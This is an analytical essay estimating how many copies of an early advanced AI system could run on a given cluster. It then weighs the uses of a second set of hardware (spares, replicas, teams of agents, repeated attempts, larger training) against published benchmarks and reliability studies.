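Inference is less efficient mainly because chips calculate much faster than they can read their memory. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every token it generates. Batching lets many copies share each read, because they all use the same weights.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, in which one chip runs a model that uses all its weights for every token. With b copies running together, the time for each of them to write one token is the longer of two times:

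- reading the weights: pP / B
- doing the arithmetic: 2Pb / C

Here p is the number of bytes per weight, B is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, and C is the number of operations it can do per second. The reading time doesn't depend on b, so extra copies add no time until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, which happens when b = pC / (2B).

An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second and reads about 3.6 × 10^12 bytes per second. If it runs a model with 20 billion weights of two bytes each, reading the weights takes 11 milliseconds and one copy's arithmetic takes only 0.04 milliseconds. It could therefore serve about 280 copies in the 11 milliseconds it needs for one. Each copy beyond that slows all the others.

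Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers a realistic case in which a rack of 72 Nvidia chips runs a model like Kimi K2. The rack has to read 500 gigabytes of weights at each step. In theory, it needs 0.87 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for one copy and 1.3 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for each of 870 copies, including the time to process 8,000 tokens of input per copy. Real racks are slower. Epoch AI fitted its performance model to 111 benchmark runs and found a fixed delay of about five milliseconds per step, which alone would limit a single copy to 200 tokens a second. The same rack can write about 400,000 tokens a second in total when it runs many copies. Even if a faster method of writing tokens tripled the single copy's speed, that copy would use less than 1% of the rack's capacity.

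Owners can make each copy faster by running fewer copies, but this greatly reduces total output. Dean calculates that a thousand specialised chips of the kind he forecasts for 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Each copy becomes 30 times as fast, but total output falls by a factor of about 15. Adding chips can also speed up a copy only so far. Spreading one copy over more chips shortens the time each chip spends reading weights, but each chip then has to exchange results with more of the others. Erdil shows that past a certain number of chips, the communication delays outweigh the time saved, and the copy slows down.

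The brain-based estimates lead to a similar conclusion. Cannell noted that 2022 chips could do about 1,000 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte. If his objection to Byrnes is right, an owner would need many chips to read a brain-sized network fast enough for one copy, and those chips could do enough arithmetic for hundreds more.

### Long contexts and long reasoning

All copies share the weights, but each copy needs its own record of what it has read and written, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. In Epoch AI's example, the cache takes up about 280 megabytes for a text of 8,500 tokens. It would take about 4 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. The rack has to read every copy's cache at every step. A model also does more arithmetic per token as the text gets longer, and the figure of 2P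 doesn't include this extra arithmetic.

Long texts therefore cut the number of copies sharply. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a second the world's newest Nvidia chips could have written at the end of 2025 if all of them had run this model:

| Input tokens for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

The fall from the shortest input to the longest is fortyfold. An AI researcher that reads papers and keeps track of a large program would be near the bottom of the table. But Epoch AI assumes that the model processes the whole input afresh for each request. A copy that works on one project all day can keep what it has already processed in memory and add to it, so the real loss should be smaller. Designers are also trying to reduce the loss. DeepSeek's V4-Pro compresses older tokens and uses only some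 of them, so it needs far less computing for long texts, according to The Decoder.

A model that writes out thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers still counts as one copy, but it finishes fewer jobs. Denain and colleagues found that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. At 50 tokens a second, a copy would need between half an hour and five and a half hours for each task. On tasks like these, the 350,000 copies would do the work of somewhere between 60,000 and 600,000 people at any given moment, and they would work day and night.

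### How the published estimates compare

Published estimates of the number of copies range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions, largely because they are for different amounts of hardware and different speeds. The table converts them to copies that each write 50 tokens a second, assuming total output stays the same.

| Estimate | Hardware | Tokens per second | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
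| Tom Davidson, quoted in *Counting AGIs* | GPT-4's training cluster | 3 million | 60,000 |
| Worked example above | Training cluster for 50 trillion tokens in 100 days | 17 million | 350,000 |
| devrandom (2024) | 24,000 H100s running a model with 70 billion parameters | 48 million | 960,000 |
| Dean | 6% of the leading company's compute, early 2027 (forecast) | 69 million | 1.4 million |
| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI's hardware for running models, late 2025 | 220 million | 4.4 million |
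| Epoch AI | The world's newest Nvidia chips, end of 2025 | 500 million to 20 billion | 10 to 400 million |

Davidson, a researcher then at Open Philanthropy, got 300,000 copies rather than 60,000 because he allowed each only ten tokens a second. The pseudonymous writer devrandom got 1.2 million at 40 tokens a second in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*. ("Compute overhang" means that enough hardware to run many copies exists before the software does.) The 1.2 million figure is high because the cluster was much too big for the model. Meta trained the model, Llama 3 70B, on 15 trillion tokens, which would have taken about eight days on 24,000 H100s by the 6PD rule and at Dean's 40% efficiency. Meta was also training a 400-billion-parameter model at the time, and the same chips could run only about 200,000 copies of that.

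Leading figures in the industry have predicted much larger numbers. *Counting AGIs*, a November 2024 essay, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected the training clusters of about 2027 to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, who suggested perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, assuming that better methods would keep the price of a token roughly constant as models improved. Dean forecasts fewer copies for early 2027, 300,000 at about 20 times human speed, but he counts only the small part of a company's hardware that he expects to run AI researchers.

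The estimates from 2025 and 2026 count workers as well as copies. Denain and colleagues estimated 7 million "digital workers" for OpenAI, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. Most of that uncertainty is about how many tokens equal a day of human work. When they divided OpenAI's compute by Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain, they got only about 100,000. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, put the worldwide total at 6.8 million. One of its methods divides the AI industry's revenue by the cost of running one worker, so it measures how many workers customers pay for, which may be fewer than the chips could run.

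### A population from the start

If the first system is trained in roughly the way current systems are, many copies of it will run from the first day, whereas the early debates pictured a single mind.

This conclusion depends on how much the system has to read to learn. Byrnes points out that a person becomes a competent engineer in about 20 years, so raising one takes only about 20 times as much computing as a year of that engineer's work. Suppose an AI learned from the same amount of experience, and learning took three times as much computing as running. A cluster that trained it in 100 days could then run only about 220 copies at human speed. A cluster that took 100 days to train the AI would have room for just one copy only if the AI learned everything it knows from about a month of experience.

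A more serious objection is that the first system might reach human ability only by using enormous amounts of computing on each problem, for example by trying thousands of approaches in parallel and keeping the best. The cluster would still run many copies, but thousands of them would have to work together to do one person's job. The earliest systems would then barely work on the largest clusters in the world. Byrnes doubts this because people run far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones, and could well find the decisive method on a small one. Even if the objection is correct, the shortage may not last long, since developers would have strong reason to reduce the computing the system needs.

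If the owners already use about half their compute to serve customers, they could also double the first system's hardware without buying chips, by turning those customers away. *Counting AGIs* cites Epoch AI research finding that AI companies do best to divide their compute about equally between training models and running them, and Denain and colleagues estimate that OpenAI uses about 44% of its compute for running models. The owners could also try to rent more compute, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of it probably lies outside the leading companies, but *Counting AGIs* expects rival buyers and security rules to put much of that out of reach.

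Loading the same weights onto a second, equal set of hardware doubles the number of copies from 350,000 to 700,000, wherever that hardware comes from. How much the extra 350,000 contribute depends partly on whether copies with the same weights think alike.

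## Two machines doing the same work

The owners can run the second set of machines as a replica of the first, with the same weights, inputs and tasks. In the earlier example, where each set runs 350,000 copies, this gives them 350,000 pairs of identical workers instead of 700,000 separate ones. Each pair does the same work as a single copy in the same time, so the second set adds neither ability nor speed.

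In return, the owners get reliability, because the work continues when one machine breaks down. With a replica in another place, the system also keeps running if someone stops one of the machines.

### What a spare adds

Suppose each set fails on 1% of days, the two fail independently, and engineers repair a broken set overnight and update it from the one that kept running. Both sets then fail on the same day with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or on 0.01% of days. A task that must run for 100 days without a break has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of finishing on one set and about a 99% chance (0.9999^100) on two.

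This depends heavily on the failures being independent. Suppose a tenth of failures have a shared cause that stops both sets at once, such as a faulty software update. The sets then fail together on 0.1% of days from shared causes and on another 0.008% by coincidence (0.9% × 0.9%). The total is about 0.11%, so the replica makes complete stoppages nine times rarer instead of a hundred, and the 100-day task survives 90% of the time. A third set would hardly help, since the shared causes would stop it too.

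On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, the shared cause was the software. The rocket carried two units with identical hardware and software to measure its orientation and movement, one in use and one as a spare. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity grew too large for the software, and the spare shut down. The unit in use failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later, according to extracts from the official report published by Universität Bielefeld. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The full report, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), explains that the specification made a unit shut down after any error because the programme had planned only for random hardware failures. A spare protects well against those, but here the rule shut down both units even though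 neither had a physical fault.

A second data centre running the same weights on the same software protects the owners against burnt-out chips and, if it is far enough away, against a fire or a local power cut. It doesn't protect them against a bug in that software, or against a problem that leads the model to a wrong conclusion.

### Saving the work instead

A checkpoint is a saved record from which interrupted work can resume. The checkpoint for a running copy of a language model is small, because the weights don't change and the key-value cache can be rebuilt from the text. A text of 128,000 tokens is about half a megabyte. Checkpoints of a training run are much larger, because they include the current weights and the figures the training program uses to adjust them, but they still fit on ordinary storage.

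Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. If each save takes time δ, the saves come τ apart and failures come M apart on average, the fraction of time lost is:

δ/τ + τ/(2M)

The second term accounts for the work lost in a failure, which is half an interval's worth on average. The loss is smallest when τ = √(2δM). If a save takes one minute and the machine fails every 100 days, the best interval is about nine hours, and the loss is about 0.4% of the machine's time. Allowing a day of repairs for each failure adds another 1%. A 100-day job would then take between 101 and 102 days on one set, and the second set would be free for other work.

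Checkpoints don't help a process that cannot pause. The Ariane units, for example, could not restart in flight because the rocket's orientation was too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown. This matters less for AI research, which can usually wait a day. The more serious problem is that if a faulty chip returns wrong numbers without stopping, the checkpoint saves them too, and the owners need some kind of comparison to notice the error.

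### Detecting an error and settling it

When two machines that should agree give different answers, at least one is wrong, but the difference doesn't reveal which. Detecting the disagreement is enough where stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two such systems from the 1980s. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart, leaving the crew to land by backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

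Three machines can run the same step and use the majority answer. If each is wrong 1% of the time, independently, at least two are wrong only about 0.03% of the time (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³). Owners with two machines can get much of this benefit by rerunning any step where the two disagree, because a random hardware error is unlikely to happen twice. Neither method would catch a software flaw, which would produce the same wrong answer every time.

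Comparison also requires that two healthy machines give identical answers, but language models' answers normally vary. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) traces much of the variation to batching. A chip adds up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on how many requests it is handling, and it rounds after each addition. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 1000 if the chip adds from left to right, because it rounds away each 0.4. It gives 1001 if the chip adds the two small numbers first. Such a difference can eventually change which token the model picks, and with it the tokens that follow. Storing and reusing parts of earlier computations has a similar effect. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that repeating a request gave the same output, token for token, when each request ran alone with this reuse switched off.

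Engineers can make a model repeat its results exactly, but this slows it down. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got 1,000 identical runs from a small model by fixing the order of additions, but throughput fell by about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the average slowdown to 34%. Its method also lets the owner give each request a seed, a number that fixes all the model's random choices, so that replicas stay identical even when they pick tokens at random. Duplicating only a few important tasks can still slow down others, because a single request that needs exact repetition can cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, as *LLM-42* (2026) reports.

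CoRun avoids much of this loss by padding every batch to the same size while the model writes. In one test with 32 requests, a step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with a fixed order of additions and 32.6 with CoRun. At CoRun's speed, two exact replicas would together produce about 30% of what the same two sets of hardware could produce running normally on separate jobs. Identical output is guaranteed only if both replicas run the same software on the same kind of hardware, so replicas similar enough to compare exactly will have the same design flaws.

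### Programs that fail together

To avoid shared flaws, engineers can have several teams write the same program separately, then choose among the programs' outputs by vote. This is called N-version programming. The case for it depends on the assumption that separate teams make unrelated mistakes, which Knight and Leveson tested in an experiment published in 1986.

Researchers asked students at two American universities to write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to read radar data, check fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran each of the 27 accepted versions on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

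Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times, while independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have done so only about 126 times. On two tests, eight versions failed together. Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

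Programs can fail together even if their programmers had no contact, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy enough that no version fails on them, and that each version has a 50% chance of failing on each of the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but here they do so on 0.25%, a hundred times as often. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) notes that if the owners deliberately use methods with different weaknesses, the programs could in theory fail together less often than independent ones would.

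In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers, using models from several developers and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle that encloses three points, they drew the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

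Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Ron and colleagues take this as strong support for N-version programming with AI, but much of the gain comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so voting among them helps much less.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the benefit of voting is lost when programs fail together, using 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting captured only 24% of the possible gain. This second result is the closer comparison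 for a replica, which by definition has the same weights as the original.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

If copies of one model share its mistakes, the owners might do better to check the first system with a different model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

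Switching to another developer seems to help only slightly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation between models' errors on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions. The correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.46 between families on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on the same 17. That is about twice as many as we would expect from the correlations between pairs, though 17 is a small number to judge from.

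Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for pairs of models that differ more deeply. They used a compression program to measure how much structure the models' writing had in common, then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on other tests. Agreement beyond chance was about half as large for the least similar pairs as for the most similar.

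The main evidence on the other side is *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which compared models on 62 tasks. The errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with one another. Claude and Gemini also performed best, which goes against Kim and colleagues' finding that better models make more similar errors. With so few tasks, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.35, but even then Claude and Gemini would be much better at catching each other's errors than two copies of either model.

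The owners of the first system may not have a second model that good, and adding weaker models to a vote can make it less accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't identify which one.

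### When a replica becomes a second worker

Two copies of a model given the same task soon begin to work differently, unless their owners force exact repetition. Each copy normally picks its next token at random, according to the model's probabilities, and then continues from that choice. If both are told to speed up the same program, after a day they may have rewritten different parts of it.

The second copy remains a spare if the owners use its output only when the first breaks down, even if its work has become very different. Using both outputs makes it a second worker, whose value depends on how much the two copies differ in ways that matter.

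Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this with estimation questions, which ask for the rough size of some quantity. They collected 2.5 million answers from fifteen models. Two answers from the same model had errors with a correlation ρ of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two different models. The number of independent answers that N such answers are worth is:

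N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

By this formula, two answers from one model are worth 1.05 independent answers, and thirty are worth 1.10. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by 1.7% in a typical case. If the model's errors on each question had cancelled out, averaging would have reduced it by at least 74%. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, and asking again doesn't remove that kind of bias. Three rounds of discussion, in which copies saw one another's answers, reduced their disagreement by 93% but hardly changed the error they shared.

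These experiments used small models with their reasoning modes switched off, on a task that gave no indication of which answer was right. A second copy is more useful when a test can identify a correct answer, because it gives the owners a second independent attempt at the problem. Copies that keep their own notes through weeks of separate work might also diverge more than two answers to one question do, though none of these experiments lasted long enough to show this.

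Drift also means that a difference between the copies' answers can no longer show that a chip is broken, because healthy copies disagree too. With one pair of copies, the owners can either keep them identical to catch hardware faults or let them drift to catch a few errors of reasoning, but not both at the same time.

### When a spare would affect takeoff

Redundancy matters for takeoff only where a failure would otherwise end the process or send it back to the beginning. Suppose a 100-day job has to start over after every failure. At a failure rate of 1% a day, one set of hardware takes 173 days on average to finish it, and two independent replicas take just over 100. For a 1,000-day job, one set would need more than 6,000 years on average, while the replicas would need about 1,050 days. With checkpoints, one set would need less than 1,020 days.

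If the owners lost every copy of the weights, they would have to repeat the training. They can prevent that by keeping a copy on disk in another building, which takes a few terabytes for a model the size of Kimi K3. Losing the data centre would be worse, since a new one could take a year or more to build. A second set of machines would let the owners keep working during that time, as long as it had the weights and recent checkpoints. Until then it could do different work from the first set, switching to the most important jobs only if the first set was lost. Both sets would need to do identical work only if even a short interruption would ruin it, which isn't true of AI research.

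## Two machines sharing work or running one larger system

AI research can survive a short interruption, so the owners of the first system will usually gain more by using the second set of machines than by keeping it as a spare. They can divide one job between the two sets, have each set attempt the same problem separately, or combine them into one system that is larger, thinks for longer or runs faster. How much they gain from each option depends partly on the fact that the first set already runs hundreds of thousands of copies of the AI.

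### Dividing one job

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that extra processors speed up only the divisible part of a job. If a fraction p of the running time is divisible and n machines share it equally, the whole job runs faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

On two machines, a job that is 90% divisible takes 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 of its original time, a speed-up of 1.82. If only half of the job is divisible, the speed-up is 1.33. Each further machine helps less, and the 90% job can never run more than ten times as fast. Thorstad (2024) uses the same limit in *Against the singularity hypothesis* to argue that a single step that is hard to improve could slow down a self-improving AI, however much the other steps improved.

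The value of p depends on how many workers already share the job. Suppose one copy would need 100 days for a piece of research, and 99 days of that work can be divided among copies. The 350,000 copies on the first set would finish the divisible part in 24 seconds, so the whole job would take a day and 24 seconds. Adding the second set would shorten it by 12 seconds.

Doubling the hardware helps far more when the owners have many unrelated jobs. Two sets of machines can fix twice as many unrelated bugs in a day as one set, although no single bug gets fixed sooner. Research falls in between, because many experiments can run at once, but the results of one batch determine which experiments are worth running next.

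Amdahl's law also leaves out the time spent on coordination. People who share a job have to explain to one another what they have done, and the number of pairs who might need to talk grows roughly as the square of the team's size. Doubling a team from eight people to sixteen raises the number of pairs from 28 to 120. Fred Brooks, who managed a large software project at IBM, warned in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

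*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks for a similar effect in teams of AI agents that build web applications. An agent is a copy that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Token use per agent fell as the team grew to about eight, then rose again. This measures resource use, so it doesn't show that sixteen agents would have finished later than eight or built something worse.

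### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured results as well as costs. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared a single agent with four kinds of small team. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In decentralised teams, the agents discussed the task as equals. In centralised teams, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. Hybrid teams had both a lead agent and some discussion between the others. Each team had the same maximum total number of steps as the single agent, so each member had fewer.

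| Task | Single agent's score | Worst team structure | Best team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the best team in financial analysis scored 63%. Across all tasks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents, with large gains in some cases and large losses in others.

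The agents' records show why the results differ so much. To build a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks to the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory (which every agent could already see) and a third to make the wall. The team used up its budget on messages, though the job had only three steps. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and ran out of steps before it had covered them properly.

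Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to lower performance where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in the results they held back to test it. They also tested each configuration on only 20 software repairs, so the 2% loss on those tasks could easily be chance.

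The study's estimates of token use are more useful for judging a second machine. To match a single agent's performance, teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens, depending on their structure. A second machine only doubles the supply of tokens. On average, that would be enough for an independent team, but not for any of the three kinds of team whose members communicate.

An experiment that gives a team and a single agent equal compute is relevant to how the owners should use extra hardware, since one agent might do more with it by thinking for longer. The experiment doesn't measure what the extra hardware adds, and a team with twice the compute may well beat a single agent with the original amount.

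Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, tested this with questions that require linking several facts. They gave single agents and five kinds of team the same total number of reasoning tokens. With 100 tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning, a debate between agents averaged 37% and a single agent 29%. With 500 tokens, the single agent led 39% to 38%. At every token limit above the smallest, a single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best.

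They explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that an agent has in front of it and M a message that it writes from C. Then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here, I is the amount of information one thing gives about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, so an agent that reads only the summary starts at a disadvantage. The argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of all the text it is given, but language models often overlook things in long texts. Tran and Kiela accept that teams could do better in that case. This exception is important for the first system because a research project lasting weeks produces more text than one copy can read at once.

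### When discussion helps

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine published studies and found that many had compared a team with one quick answer from a single agent. In 53 of the 123 comparisons that teams had won against one quick answer, the advantage disappeared once the single agent could make several attempts. Against baselines with repeated attempts or an equal budget, teams scored about four percentage points lower on average.

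Part of the reason is that discussion takes a lot of reading. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest answers before writing a new one, the tokens would pay for this many separate attempts:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the agent writes; the rest are the question it reads. For five agents, two rounds and r = ½, the formula gives 10 + 10 = 20, so the debate has to do better than twenty separate attempts by the same model.

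Discussion can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Suppose that in each round, 20% of the agents with wrong answers switch to the right one and 10% of those with right answers switch to a wrong one. A group that starts with 50% right improves to 55%, but a group that starts with 80% right falls to 76%. Both move towards 67%, where the switches cancel out. Discussion therefore helps most with questions that the model usually gets wrong, as long as a good argument persuades more agents than a bad one.

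All of this concerns agents who start with the same information. Suppose instead that three agents each see one coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Any two of them can only guess, even after pooling what they saw, but all three together can answer with certainty. Copies that run different experiments also each have results that the others lack, which is the best reason to expect the first system's copies to gain from working together. But the copies also have to use what they hear. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a four-choice question among copies of one openly available model, their debate did worse than random guessing.

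### Separate attempts at the same problem

The owners can avoid most of the cost of coordination by having the machines attempt the same problem separately. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at a problem has a 20% chance of success, two attempts raise the chance to 36%. If each attempt takes a day and the owners keep trying, one machine needs five days on average and two machines need 2.8. The speed-up is 2 − p, where p is the chance of success per attempt, so it is close to 2 for hard problems and close to 1 for easy ones.

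In practice the gain is smaller, because some problems are much harder than others. Suppose the model has a 40% chance per attempt of solving any given problem in one half of a set, and can't solve the other half at all. Its average success rate on one attempt is still 20%, but a second attempt raises it only to 32%. Copies with the same weights tend to fail on the same problems, as was also the case in the experiments with duplicate programs.

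In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how many real software bugs a model called DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct could fix with repeated attempts. It fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. If every bug had been equally hard, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. Since 250 attempts is about eight doublings from one, each doubling added five percentage points on average.

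Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, models an "inference loss" that shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. If the share of unsolved bugs followed the same pattern, each doubling of attempts would remove about 8% of the remaining failures, based on the figures from Brown and colleagues. A second attempt would then raise the success rate from 15.9% to roughly 22%, compared with 29% if attempts were independent and all bugs were equally hard.

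The first system's owners would already have 350,000 attempts, so a second set of hardware would help much only with a narrow range of problems. If each copy has a one in 100,000 chance of success, the first set already has a 97% chance of at least one success. If each copy's chance is one in 100 million, doubling the hardware raises the overall chance only from 0.35% to 0.7%. The second set makes a large difference for problems in between, such as those where each copy's chance is one in a million and doubling raises the overall chance from 30% to 50%.

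These successes are useful only if somebody can recognise them. A software company can run tests on a repaired program, and a proof checker can verify a mathematical argument written in a formal language. A check that makes occasional mistakes works well for easy problems and badly for hard ones. Suppose it passes every right answer and also 5% of wrong ones. If 20% of attempts are right, about a sixth of the answers that pass are wrong, but if only 1% are right, about five-sixths of the answers that pass are wrong. Repeated attempts are most valuable for hard problems, which need a nearly perfect check.

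Without a way to check answers, the owners can take a majority vote, but this gains much less. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives averages for 14 pairings of a model with a test, from experiments by Choi and colleagues in 2025. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote among five answers 74.7% and a debate among five agents 71.5%. The vote used five times the compute of a single answer and gained 7.7 percentage points. Voting between two answers would gain nothing over a single answer, because the vote ties whenever they differ.

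AI research is fairly well suited to this, because a developer can often measure whether a change to a training method works. But measuring this also takes compute, so the owners can't use all of the second set of hardware to generate ideas.

### Training one larger model

The owners could instead use both sets to train a better model. A model's loss measures how well it predicts text. If the model gave the token that came next a probability of q, the loss for that token is −ln q. The model's loss is the average over a large amount of text that it didn't see in training. A model that always gave the token that came next a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

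In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Doubling the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 3% (2^−0.05 ≈ 0.966). Halving the loss would take twenty doublings, or about a million times as much compute. Thorstad cites such power laws as evidence that intelligence does not grow in proportion to computing power.

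Still, small changes in loss can accompany large changes in ability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports how well the company's models predict its own code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, had a loss of 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics with a model whose loss was about 0.76. At 3.4% per doubling, going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take about two and a half doublings, and going from GPT-4 to 0.76 would take about five more. This comparison is rough, because OpenAI also improved its methods and Kaplan's exponent comes from other text, but it suggests that a single doubling could make a noticeable difference.

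One reason is that long tasks magnify small improvements. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 200-step task without a mistake 13% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it does so 37% of the time, almost three times as often.

Loss is an incomplete measure, however. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. OpenAI accepts that reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its loss. It also doesn't know how low the loss can go, because no model can predict text perfectly. As models approach the minimum, OpenAI expects smaller cuts in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence.

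Training a larger model would also leave the owners with fewer copies. Suppose they double the training compute by making both the model and its training text about 1.41 (√2) times as large, and train for 100 days as before. By the earlier formula for the number of copies, the two sets could then run about 490,000 copies of the new model at 50 tokens a second, compared with 700,000 of the old one. Both sets would also spend the 100 days on training instead of research. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether the new model can do things that no number of old copies could.

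### Thinking longer and thinking faster

The owners can get better answers from the existing model by letting it reason for longer. In tests by Tran and Kiela, a single agent's average score rose from 29% to 39% when its budget rose from 100 tokens to 500. With a second set of machines, every copy could write twice as many tokens per problem, and the system would still finish as many problems a day. Each problem would take twice as long, though, because the extra hardware adds copies without making any of them faster.

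Speeding up a single copy is difficult because each token depends on the ones before it. Extra chips can share the calculations for each token, but they can't shorten the fixed delay between tokens. On Epoch AI's 72-chip rack, a lone copy needs about 0.87 milliseconds per token in theory, plus a fixed delay of about five milliseconds. A second rack could at best halve the 0.87 milliseconds, cutting the total from 5.87 to 5.43 milliseconds. The time needed to send data between the racks could easily cancel that 8% gain.

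An exception is a chip that serves so many copies that its arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. Moving half of the copies to another chip can then double the speed of each. The H100 in the earlier example takes about 22 milliseconds to write one token each for 560 copies, and 11 milliseconds for 280. Halving the number again would not make the copies faster, because the chip would still have to read all the weights.

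### Chess, Go and weather forecasts

Chess programs have used extra hardware to get better results for longer than language models have. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. Doubling the hardware lets the program look only about a third of a move further.

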